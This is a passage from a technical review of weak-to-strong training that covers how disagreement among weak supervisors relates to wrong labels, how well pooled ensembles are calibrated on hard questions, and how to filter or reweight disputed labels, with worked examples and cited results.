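Supervisors may also disagree because several answers are acceptable. Hamidieh and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was least useful on a summarization task, where models can write different but equally good summaries. It was most useful on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. This limits how well disagreement can identify wrong labels when supervisors are complementary. If each supervisor is right on different questions, the others will often disagree with its correct answers.

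Repeating the question helps to separate random variation from lasting differences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares how often two different annotators disagree with how often one annotator gives two different answers to the same question. Code the answers as +1 and −1, and let τ be the variance between annotators' average answers to that question. Then

disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

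If every annotator answers at random, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. If half always say yes and half always say no, different annotators still disagree 50% of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 1. In the first table of this section, if each supervisor draws its answers from its stated probabilities, the group at 0.5 has a τ of 0. The group at 0.95 and 0.05 has a τ of 0.81, because each supervisor in that group contradicts itself only 9.5% of the time. Hamidieh and colleagues make the same subtraction for language models, using similarity of meaning instead of exact matches.

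A high τ shows that the difference is lasting, but not what causes it. Half of the supervisors may have learned a misconception, or they may reflect one side of a real dispute. The cancellation argument also applies here, because the supervisors' predictions would look the same in both cases.

In Kohli's data, 100 people labelled each item. Disagreement among the nine models had a correlation of 0.30 with disagreement among the people and −0.34 with whether the models' majority label was right, so it was about as good a sign of a contested question as of a wrong label. The two often overlapped. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the models' "wrong" answer.

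However, ambiguity does not explain all the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Where fewer annotators agreed, a soft label based on the human votes may be a better target than the majority answer. The votes of Kohli's panel would not have produced this soft label, because they differed most from the human votes on the items that divided people most.

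## Is an ensemble better calibrated than its members on hard cases?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so weak supervisors with pooled labels form one. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident and harms it if they are already calibrated. Models are often overconfident on hard questions, so averaging usually helps there, but it helps less when the members make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, not from weak supervisors.

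### Two supervisors that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose two supervisors answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of questions, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the other 32%. When they agree, they are right 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% of the time.

If each supervisor always gives its answer a probability of 0.80, each is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Their linear pool is 0.80 when they agree, which is 14 percentage points too low. When they disagree, the pool is 0.5, which is correct because both answers are equally likely to be right. The pool's ECE is therefore 0.68 × 0.14 = 0.10.

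If each supervisor instead assigns its answer a probability of 0.95, each is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The pooled probability is then 0.95 when they agree, which is almost exactly right, and 0.5 when they disagree.

If the second supervisor is a copy of the first, the pool equals either supervisor's prediction, so averaging changes nothing.

| Supervisors | Confidence of each | ECE of each | ECE of pool | Brier score of each | Brier score of pool |
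|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| Independent | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.183 | 0.118 |
| Copies | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Copies | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

Pooling two independent supervisors that each have a confidence of 0.80 makes ECE worse but improves the Brier score. The pool separates the questions on which they agree from those on which they disagree, which neither supervisor can do alone. A pool can therefore be a better source of soft labels than its members even when it is less well calibrated.

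Real supervisors are neither fully independent nor copies of each other. In a typical pair from Cui and colleagues' science experiment, each supervisor was right 71% of the time, and when both agreed, they were right 78% of the time. If each supervisor gave its answers a probability of 0.71, the pooled probability would be 7 points too low on the questions where they agreed. If their errors were independent, it would be 15 points too low.

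### Why averaging lowers confidence

The underconfidence in the example reflects a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, use a score that shows why. Let Y be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let p be the predicted probability of yes. Their deviation from calibration is

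DC = average of [(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The first term is the Brier score. The second is what the Brier score would be if the predictions were calibrated, because an event with probability p gives an average squared difference of p(1 − p). DC is therefore zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For a linear pool Q of supervisors with probabilities q_i and weights w_i, the algebra gives

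DC(Q) = Σ w_i DC(q_i) − 2 × average of Σ w_i (q_i − Q)²

The last sum is the variance of the supervisors' probabilities. If every supervisor is calibrated, the pool's DC is minus twice the average variance, so any disagreement makes the pool underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reaches the same result for a wider class of forecasts.

In the example, the calibrated pair's variance is 0.09 on the 32% of questions where the supervisors disagree and zero on the rest, so its pooled DC is −0.058. Pooling lowers the DC of the pair with a confidence of 0.95 by 0.130, from 0.135 to 0.005.

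The variance comes from the disputed questions, but the pool is underconfident on the agreed ones. The two supervisors sometimes disagree, so each must have some information that the other lacks. Their agreement should therefore raise confidence above 0.80, but averaging cannot raise it above that level.

DC can also be near zero for a badly calibrated model, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. This matters when a dataset mixes easy and hard questions.

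Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, make a related argument for questions with many possible answers. A pool's confidence in its top answer cannot exceed the members' average confidence in their own top answers. If the members' average confidence matches their average accuracy, a pool that is more accurate than they are must be underconfident. For example, if three independent supervisors are each 80% confident and 80% accurate, their majority answer is right 89.6% of the time, but the pool's average confidence is only 70.4%. Wu and Gales note that the proof compares averages over a whole dataset and does not show whether the pool is underconfident at each level of confidence.

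### Recalibrating the pool

The simplest remedy is to extremize the pool by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. In the example, a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4, while the correct odds when the supervisors agree are 0.64 / 0.04 = 16, which is 4 squared, so the right factor is 2. For supervisors that are copies of each other it is 1, and for the pair from Cui and colleagues' experiment it would be about 1.4. A researcher cannot work out the factor from the pooled probability alone. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post that reviews this literature, cites an analysis of real forecasts in which the best factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92.

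Machine-learning researchers usually do this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant T. On a yes-or-no question, this divides the log-odds by T, so a temperature of 0.5 multiplies them by 2.

Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy is to pass the pool through a beta transform, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives the general form, which has two parameters, α and β. When both equal 1, the pool stays the same. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that equal parameters above 1 push probabilities away from 0.5. With α = β = 3, the transform is

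B(Q) = 10Q³ − 15Q⁴ + 6Q⁵

This turns 0.80 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it corrects the pool in the example almost perfectly. Unequal parameters allow different corrections for yes and no.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes removing the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, which reduces the pool's variance. Rahaman and Thiery tried trimmed averages and medians on neural networks and found no consistent gain over a plain average.

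Extremizing, temperature scaling and the beta transform all need anchors to set their parameters, although a single parameter may need very few. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on 950 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and fitted one temperature for the pool on another 50. ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.033, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across choices of the 50. More flexible methods overfitted the small sample. Fitting the temperature on the training images did not work, so the anchors must be examples the models have not trained on.

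A researcher can scale the members before pooling or scale the pool afterwards. Scaling the members makes their probabilities comparable. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) shows that a model whose scores are M times too large counts M times as much in the combined score. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of language models that check financial reports, cites earlier work in which scaling each language model separately before pooling cut calibration error by 46%. Scaling the pool can correct the underconfidence that comes from averaging calibrated predictions, which scaling the members cannot.

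The order of scaling and pooling can also change the label. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling the members can change the pool's answer, even though it never changes any member's answer. Suppose three supervisors give yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.35, which average 0.52. Scaling each with a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.99, 0.16 and 0.22, and the average falls to 0.46, so the pool's answer becomes no. Scaling the pool instead would raise 0.52 slightly and keep the answer at yes.

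### Results from deep ensembles

Most of the experiments use deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed them as a source of uncertainty estimates. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, going from one network to ten cut the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7% and the log loss (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class) from 0.959 to 0.789. But log loss and the Brier score both improve when a model becomes more accurate, so these results do not show that the ensemble was better calibrated.

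Rahaman and Thiery separated the two effects on CIFAR-100. The Brier scores in the table sum squared differences over all 100 classes, so they cannot be compared with the yes-or-no scores above.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Pool of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Single network after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
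| Pool of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |
| Pool scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.303 |

The results match the two-supervisor example. Averaging overconfident networks reduced ECE, and averaging calibrated networks made it six times as large. The averaged calibrated networks still had a better Brier score than a single network because they were more accurate.

Adding more members can make the underconfidence worse. In a small-data experiment on CIFAR-10, the networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and makes networks less confident. ECE was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for a pool of four and 0.139 for a pool of fifteen, while the Brier score kept improving. After recalibration, pools of every size had an ECE of about 0.03.

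Rahaman and Thiery also fitted one shared temperature to all the members to calibrate the pool. This left each member slightly overconfident, like the supervisors with a confidence of 0.95 in the example. A researcher who uses only the pool therefore doesn't need the members to be calibrated.

Wu and Gales tested pools of ten networks on CIFAR-100 and found that recalibration helped a lot when the pool was badly calibrated. A pool of LeNets, which are small and inaccurate networks, had an ECE of 0.116 without scaling, 0.032 when they scaled the members and 0.022 when they scaled the pool. For one of the more accurate designs, the pool's ECE was 0.016 without scaling, and neither method made a clear difference. They also combined four network designs, weighting the most accurate ones most heavily, which is closer to a group of different weak supervisors. That pool was slightly underconfident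 even though they had calibrated each design separately, and scaling it reduced ECE from 0.022 to 0.012.

### Language-model ensembles and judge panels

Studies of language models have measured less, and several of them pool one model's answers to different wordings of the same request. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests models that control robots from written instructions. Averaging a model's confidence over 20 rephrasings of each instruction reduced calibration error on all three groups of tasks, and the error generally fell as the number of rephrasings grew. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) uses a pool of 100 equivalent instructions for a model that judges images, and compares a plain average with two weighted ones. These methods can remove errors caused by the wording of a request, but not a misconception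 that the model has however the request is worded.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) combines different language models and trains a separate model to predict, from their pattern of agreement, whether an answer is correct. It reports better calibration than the language models' own confidence. The method recalibrates after pooling and needs labelled examples.

Hamidieh and colleagues report that adding disagreement between models improves "ranking calibration", by which they mean AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so squaring every probability would make a calibrated model miscalibrated without changing its AUROC. Their result therefore does not show whether answers with a pooled probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

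Kohli's panel of nine judges, described in the last section, does allow a rough check. With the vote share as a soft label, a unanimous answer gets a probability of 1. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, so that label is overconfident by 9 points. The average judge was wrong on 32% of items, so a single judge's vote, treated the same way, is overconfident by 32 points. Unlike the pools of calibrated networks, this panel is overconfident, because each vote counts as complete certainty and the judges share many errors.

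### How to choose the hard cases

A model that is well calibrated overall may not be well calibrated on hard questions, and the answer depends on how the researcher selects them. The worst way is to take the questions that the model got wrong, because any model will look overconfident on those. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 0.80 on 100 questions and gets 20 of them wrong. On those 20, its confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is zero.

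Measuring calibration only on the questions where the members disagree is also misleading, because it favours the ensemble. In the two-supervisor example, each supervisor is calibrated over all the questions and the pool is not. On the disputed questions, however, each supervisor gives its answers a probability of 0.80 but is right only half the time, so it looks overconfident by 30 points. The pool gives 0.5 on these questions, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

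Using questions that other models get wrong reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the members are more likely to get those questions wrong too.

A sound definition of "hard" uses something fixed before anyone looks at the ensemble's answers, such as the amount of noise added to an image, how much an input differs from the training data, the number of steps in a problem or a difficulty rating from people. If a model is overconfident on questions chosen this way, the selection did not cause the overconfidence.

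### Corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used the first kind of definition. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on 80 corrupted versions (16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths). They also tested on corrupted data from Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements. The table shows the median ECE over the corrupted versions of each dataset for a single network, the same network after temperature scaling on clean data, and an ensemble of ten networks.

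| Dataset | Single network | Single network, temperature-scaled | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

The ensemble's advantage on images was larger where calibration was poor. In the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 results, ECE was at least 0.288 for the single network, 0.180 after temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage does not seem to come from its size alone. On Criteo, the ensemble had a better Brier score than the single network but no better ECE.

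The formula for DC suggests why ensembles beat temperature scaling on corrupted images. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, while the correction from averaging depends on how much the members disagree. They probably disagree more on images that are harder to recognize.

Rahaman and Thiery found the opposite on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. A single network had an ECE of 0.066, while the pool's was 0.151. Their networks had trained with mixup, which had already made them less confident. Averaging lowered confidence in both experiments, but this helped only where the members were too confident. Scaling the pool brought its ECE down to 0.017.

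They also measured difficulty by how far each test image was from the nearest training image, using a network trained without labels to compare images. As distance increased, the pools' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so they became more overconfident, whatever the amount of mixup.

In the largest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Their hard cases came from real changes, such as a different scanner or hospital population. Ensembles of three were better calibrated than their members on the changed data, whichever recalibration method the researchers used. Ensembles of fine-tuned large pretrained models were the best calibrated, and these models resemble weak supervisors more closely than networks trained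 from scratch do.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that the best order for recalibration depends on the data. Scaling the pool was usually better on data like the training set, and scaling the members before pooling was better on data that differed from it. This is probably because a pool of calibrated members is underconfident on familiar data, which offsets the overconfidence that appears when the data change. Scaling the pool on familiar data removes that underconfidence.

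This applies to weak-to-strong training, where people can provide anchors for questions they can check but need labels for harder questions they cannot check. Based on the image results, a researcher in that position should scale each supervisor separately and not scale the pool.

Ensembles can still be overconfident when no member can give the right answer. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other kinds. Ensembles did best of the methods tested, but less than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. No member could name the right class for the unfamiliar bacteria, so averaging could only lower the confidence of the wrong answers.

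### Shared errors on hard questions

Kohli's data give some evidence that models share more errors on hard questions. Disagreement among his human annotators measures difficulty independently of the models. All nine judges were wrong together on about 11% of the items in the third of the data that divided people most, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this difference is expected because each judge is wrong more often on hard items. But the panel's effective number of votes was also higher on the items with clear human agreement, which suggests that the judges' errors are more closely linked on disputed items.

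Changing the two-supervisor example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each supervisor is right on 95% of the easy two-thirds of questions and 50% of the hard third, which still averages 80%. Neither can tell easy questions from hard ones, so each gives all its answers a confidence of 0.80. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence. It compares the case where the supervisors' errors on hard questions are independent with the case where they are identical. Errors on easy questions are assumed to be independent in both cases.

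| Prediction | Easy questions | Hard questions, independent errors | Hard questions, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | −15 | +30 | +30 |
| Pool | −18 | +15 | +30 |
| One supervisor, recalibrated on easy anchors | 0 | +45 | +45 |
| Pool, recalibrated on easy anchors | 0 | +25 | +50 |

Without recalibration, the pool halves the overconfidence on hard questions if the supervisors' errors on them are independent and does nothing if they are identical. Recalibrating on easy anchors makes every prediction worse on the hard questions. It does the most harm to a pool with identical errors, because the supervisors are right on 99.7% of the easy questions on which they agree. The recalibrated pool therefore assigns a probability of 0.997 to their agreed answers, even on hard questions where they are right half the time.

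Adding hard questions to the anchors only partly solves this. If errors are independent and the anchors are drawn from all the questions, the correct probability to assign to an agreed answer is 0.89. The recalibrated pool then has an ECE of zero over the whole dataset but is still 19 points overconfident on the hard third. A researcher would notice this only by checking the hard questions separately.

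Difficulty also produces correlated errors when supervisors share no misconception. If errors are independent within each group, both supervisors are wrong on 8.5% of all questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent overall, which gives an error correlation of 0.28. Some of the error correlation that studies report between language models may therefore come from questions that are hard for every model rather than from shared misconceptions. Correlation caused by difficulty is less harmful, because the models may still disagree on those questions and lower the pool's confidence.

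### An experiment that would decide it

None of these experiments pooled weak supervisors and measured calibration on questions that were too hard for them. Cui and colleagues did pool weak supervisors, but they reported no calibration measure. The test would not require new methods:

1. Choose a set of questions with known answers and difficulty ratings from people, and divide it into easy and hard questions before running any model.
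2. Fine-tune about five weak supervisors from different developers on easy questions. As a control, fine-tune five copies of one model with different random seeds, which should share more errors.
3. Set aside some easy questions as anchors, and use them to fit one temperature for each supervisor and one for the pool.
4. On the hard questions, compare the average supervisor, the best supervisor, the plain pool, the pool of scaled supervisors and the scaled pool.
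5. For each one, report average confidence minus accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. Report the correlation between the supervisors' errors separately for easy and hard questions.

About 1,000 hard questions should be enough to detect a five-point gap. If a supervisor is right 65% of the time, chance moves its measured accuracy by about 1.5 points with 1,000 questions and 4.8 points with 100, so a gap of that size would be easy to miss in the smaller sample.

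If the plain pool is less overconfident than the average supervisor on the hard questions, averaging helps where labels are least reliable. If the two are equally overconfident and the supervisors' errors are much more correlated than on the easy questions, the supervisors are behaving like copies of one another. Adding more supervisors of the same kind would then not fix the labels, and recalibrating the pool on easy anchors would make them worse.

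## What should training do with the examples the supervisors dispute?

A student trained on every weak label can be less accurate than its supervisor. Researchers have therefore tried dropping doubtful examples, giving them less weight, softening their labels and letting the student label them itself. Dropping them usually helps, but the examples that remain are mostly easy. The most promising remedy is to train the student without the doubtful examples at first, then use its own confident answers to bring some of them back. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one supervisor, and the only direct test of dropping examples that two supervisors dispute gave mixed results.

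### Four choices and their costs

Suppose the student trains on one supervisor's label q for each example, and the researcher uses a second supervisor's labels to find disputes. As before, p is the student's probability of yes and h is its own answer, coded as 0 or 1.

In the earlier example, the student cannot tell three questions apart. The correct answer to each is yes, and their labels are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.05. The second supervisor gives the last question 0.95, so its label of 0.05 is in dispute. The student's prediction for all three ends up at the weighted average of their labels.

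| Treatment of the disputed example | Its loss | Student's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it unchanged | CE(p, q) | 0.48 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0.70 |
| Give it half the weight | v × CE(p, q), with v = 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Soften its label to the supervisors' average | CE(p, q′), with q′ = 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Use the student's answer, if it is yes | CE(p, h), with h = 1 | 0.80 |
| Use the student's answer, if it is no | CE(p, h), with h = 0 | 0.47 |

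Each choice has a cost:

- Dropping the example means that the student learns nothing from the question, even if the label was right.
- A lower weight keeps some of the information in the label, but a wrong label still pulls the student the wrong way, and the researcher has to choose the weights.
- A softer label is not neutral. A target of 0.5 trains the student to be unsure, even on a question that it could have answered. This is what happens to disputed examples when the researcher trains on a linear pool.
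- The student's own answer brings in no outside information, and it reinforces the student's mistakes.

The disputed label may also be correct. If the right answer to all three questions is no, keeping the label gives 0.48, just enough to get all three right. Dropping the label, halving its weight or softening it makes the student wrong on all three. In the typical pair from Cui and colleagues' science experiment, half of a supervisor's disputed labels were right, so this case is common.

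### One supervisor or several

Researchers have identified doubtful labels in different ways, but few have compared supervisors with one another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a two-supervisor agreement filter, mainly as a baseline for their own single-supervisor method. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) combined six sources of labels in *DC-W2S*.

The other studies used a single supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) and *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) asked the supervisor each question several times and treated inconsistent answers as doubtful. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026; not the group behind the 2024 theoretical analysis) trained the student to predict which questions it could answer without the supervisor.

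| Method | Supervisors | Treatment of doubtful labels | Extra labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | Two | Drops them | None |
| Learned filter (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | One | Drops them | Examples from a similar task |
| Guo and Yang | One, asked repeatedly | Drops them or gives them less weight | None |
| Shi and colleagues | One, asked ten times | Drops them, then has the student relabel them | None |
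| Lang and colleagues | One | Uses the student's label where the student probably knows the answer | Examples from another task |
| Chan and colleagues | Six | Drops some groups and keeps others | True final answers |

Asking one supervisor repeatedly cannot expose a consistent misconception, but the same formulas would also work with answers from different supervisors.

### Strong students learn wrong labels

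A strong student can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. Guo and Yang trained Llama3-8B on labels from the weaker Llama2-7B for a dataset of everyday moral judgements. The supervisor was right 79.0% of the time, but the student scored only 60.5%. When the student trained only on the half of questions that the supervisor had answered most consistently, it scored 80.9%.

Wrong labels can also damage abilities that the student already has. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took a student that solved 45.8% of a set of competition math problems and trained it on 500 problems labeled by a much smaller model, Gemma3-1B. The student's score fell to 43.0% when they chose the 500 problems at random, but rose to 51.1% when they chose the ones whose labels a learned filter rated most likely to be right. Training on ground truth gave a similar score, 51.7%.

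In Shi and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B labelled arithmetic word problems for a 70-billion-parameter student. Training on all the labels gave a PGR of 0.07, and training on only the consistent ones gave 0.99. Accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%, because the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling was about 5.6 percentage points.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wrong labels, because a filter also changes which questions the student sees. A chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues comes closer. Their learned filter selected puzzles on which 95.3% of the supervisor's moves matched the official solution. They then replaced the other 4.7% with the official moves and retrained the student. The largest student scored 43.6%, slightly below its 44.1% with the uncorrected labels. The few wrong labels therefore did no measurable harm, although a chess engine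 often rated the supervisor's move above the official one, so some of them were not really wrong.

### Keeping only the examples on which supervisors agree

The agreement filter keeps examples on which two weak models give the same answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested it on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. They compared it with random selection, selection by one supervisor's confidence and their own learned filter, always training on the same number of examples.

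The table shows recovery, the share of the gain from ground-truth training that each student achieved. OLMo2-1B supervised the OLMo2 students, and Qwen3-0.6B supervised the Qwen3 students. For the confidence column, the supervisor saw five worked examples before giving its probabilities.

| Student | Random selection | Two supervisors agree | One supervisor's confidence | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
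| OLMo2-1B | 90.8% | 93.8% | 106.2% | 113.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.3% | 66.7% | 79.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 12.2% | 39.2% | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | 87.7% | 93.0% | 103.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 60.5% | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 75.0% | 93.4% | 101.3% |

The agreement filter beat random selection for five of the eight students and did worse for the three largest Qwen3 students. The differences in accuracy were small, from 2.0 points better (OLMo2-13B) to 1.3 points worse (Qwen3-4B). The filter may have done worse for those three because two small models agree mostly on questions that a larger student can already answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMo2-13B gained the most from the filter.

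In all eight cases, one supervisor's confidence after five worked examples was a better guide than agreement between two supervisors. This is a reason not to add a second supervisor only to filter the first one's labels. However, the experiment covers only two pairs of supervisors, and pairs that share fewer errors might do better.

The learned filter, the small network that reads the supervisor's internal activations, was the best method for seven of the eight students. By Uzunoğlu and colleagues' significance tests, students trained with it did as well as students trained on ground-truth labels in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

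The disadvantage of the learned filter is that it needs labelled data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 labelled exam questions from MMLU, then applied it to the other datasets. With the Qwen3 supervisor, its AUROC for detecting correct labels was at least 0.997 on three of the five target datasets, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on a set of questions about social situations. The near-perfect scores may mean that those three datasets share questions with MMLU, in which case the other two are a fairer test.

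The filter can work with less data, though its AUROC on chess fell from 0.96 with 50,000 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.76 with 100. It does not transfer between different kinds of task. A filter trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

In these experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used ground truth to count the supervisor's correct labels in each dataset, and they kept that many examples, up to 2,000. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a researcher without ground truth would not know that number.

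### The bias towards easy examples

Supervisors agree with one another, and answer consistently, mostly on easy questions. Filtering for agreement or consistency therefore makes the training set easier as well as changing the accuracy of its labels.

Shi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and kept the problems on which a large enough share of the answers matched. As they raised the required share to 100%, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% of the set to 4.3%. The student improved at first as the labels became more accurate, then got worse as the harder problems disappeared.

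The learned filter has the same bias. Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to 2,749 olympiad problems that Qwen3-1.7B had tried to solve. The easiest band made up 12% of the problems but 57% of the 416 that the filter kept. The two hardest bands made up 67% of the problems but 12% of those kept. About 80% of the kept labels were right in the easiest band, compared with about 20% in the two hardest.

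Chess puzzles have numerical difficulty ratings, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues could test whether easier examples explain the filter's success. They built a control set by choosing puzzles at random, with the same mix of difficulty levels as the filter's selection. The control therefore includes the same share of easy puzzles, but without the filter's ability to recognize correct labels. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each Qwen3 student solved after training on 50,000 puzzles.

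| Training puzzles | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, with the filter's difficulty mix | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Learned filter | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Official solutions | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The easier mix accounts for 2.7 of the 3.3 points that the filter gained over random selection for the smallest student, and 2.7 of the 8.4 points for the 4B student. The two largest students, the kind that weak-to-strong training is meant for, did worse with the easier mix than with random puzzles, so the filter helped them despite its bias toward easier puzzles.

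The learned filter did not always close the gap in the chess experiments. With OLMo2-1B as the supervisor, the 13B student solved 41.5% of the puzzles, compared with 54.5% when trained on official solutions.

Filtering each difficulty level separately would keep hard questions in the training set, but it would mostly add errors if, as in the olympiad figures, only a fifth of the highest-rated labels on hard problems are right. The hard questions need better labels, and filtering can only select among the existing ones.

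### How strict should the filter be?

If a filter gives each label a score, the researcher must choose a cut-off. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a rule that uses a small set of anchors from the target task. For each possible cut-off θ, the researcher counts the n(θ) anchors whose labels score at least θ, and finds the share of those labels that are wrong, r(θ). That share could be low by luck, so the rule adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one:

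U(θ) = r(θ) + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n(θ))]

For a cut-off fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most U(θ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule picks the lowest cut-off for which U(θ) is at most a chosen limit, to keep as many examples as possible.

In the chess test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 anchors, a limit of 10% wrong labels and δ = 0.1. The resulting cut-off of 0.895 kept 16% of the puzzles. About 474 anchors scored that high, which gives a margin of 0.049, so the rule allowed at most 5.1% of those anchors to have wrong labels.

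However, the guarantee applies only to a cut-off fixed in advance, and the rule tries thousands and selects one that passes. The standard correction divides δ by the number of cut-offs. With 3,000 of them, the margin at 474 anchors rises to 0.104, which is over the limit even if every label is right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the best bound at any cut-off was 0.151, so the corrected rule would keep nothing. They therefore report the uncorrected rule, which has no formal guarantee when the cut-off is chosen on the same anchors, though its error rate on new puzzles stayed below 10%. They suggest either trying only about 100 cut-offs or choosing the cut-off on one set of anchors and checking it on another.

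Agreement filters are easier to check because they have few possible cut-offs. With five supervisors that answer yes or no, a filter can require at least three, at least four, or all five to agree. A researcher who decides in advance to keep only unanimous labels needs no correction for trying several cut-offs. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of their 319 unanimous items. The margin at δ = 0.1 is 0.060, so the true error rate is at most about 15% with 90% confidence.

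As with recalibration, easy anchors provide little information about hard questions. Even with suitable anchors, the bound applies to the average over all the labels kept, most of which are on easy questions.

### Giving doubtful examples less weight

Reweighting keeps every question in the training set but reduces the influence of doubtful labels. Guo and Yang base the weights on how often the supervisor repeats an answer. They ask each question N times in slightly different forms, by reordering the options or having GPT-4o rephrase the question. If f_k is the share of the N responses that give answer k, each response with answer k gets the weight

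S_k = e^(f_k / T) / Σ_j e^(f_j / T)

where T is 0.2 and the sum runs over the different answers that the supervisor gave. The loss for the question is the average of the N separate losses, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the supervisor gives one answer three times and another twice. Each response with the first answer gets a weight of 0.73 and each with the second gets 0.27, so the average weight over the five responses is 0.55. If all five responses had been the same, the average would be 1, so the disputed question counts about half as much as an undisputed one.

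The weights also change the label. The more common answer gets 60% of the responses but 80% of the total weight, so the target is sharper than the vote share. This sharpening helps if the most common answer is usually right, but harms the student if the supervisor tends to repeat its mistakes.

Guo and Yang compared this with a filter that keeps the half of the questions whose answer shares have the lowest entropy. They used four datasets and four pairs of models, for 16 comparisons.

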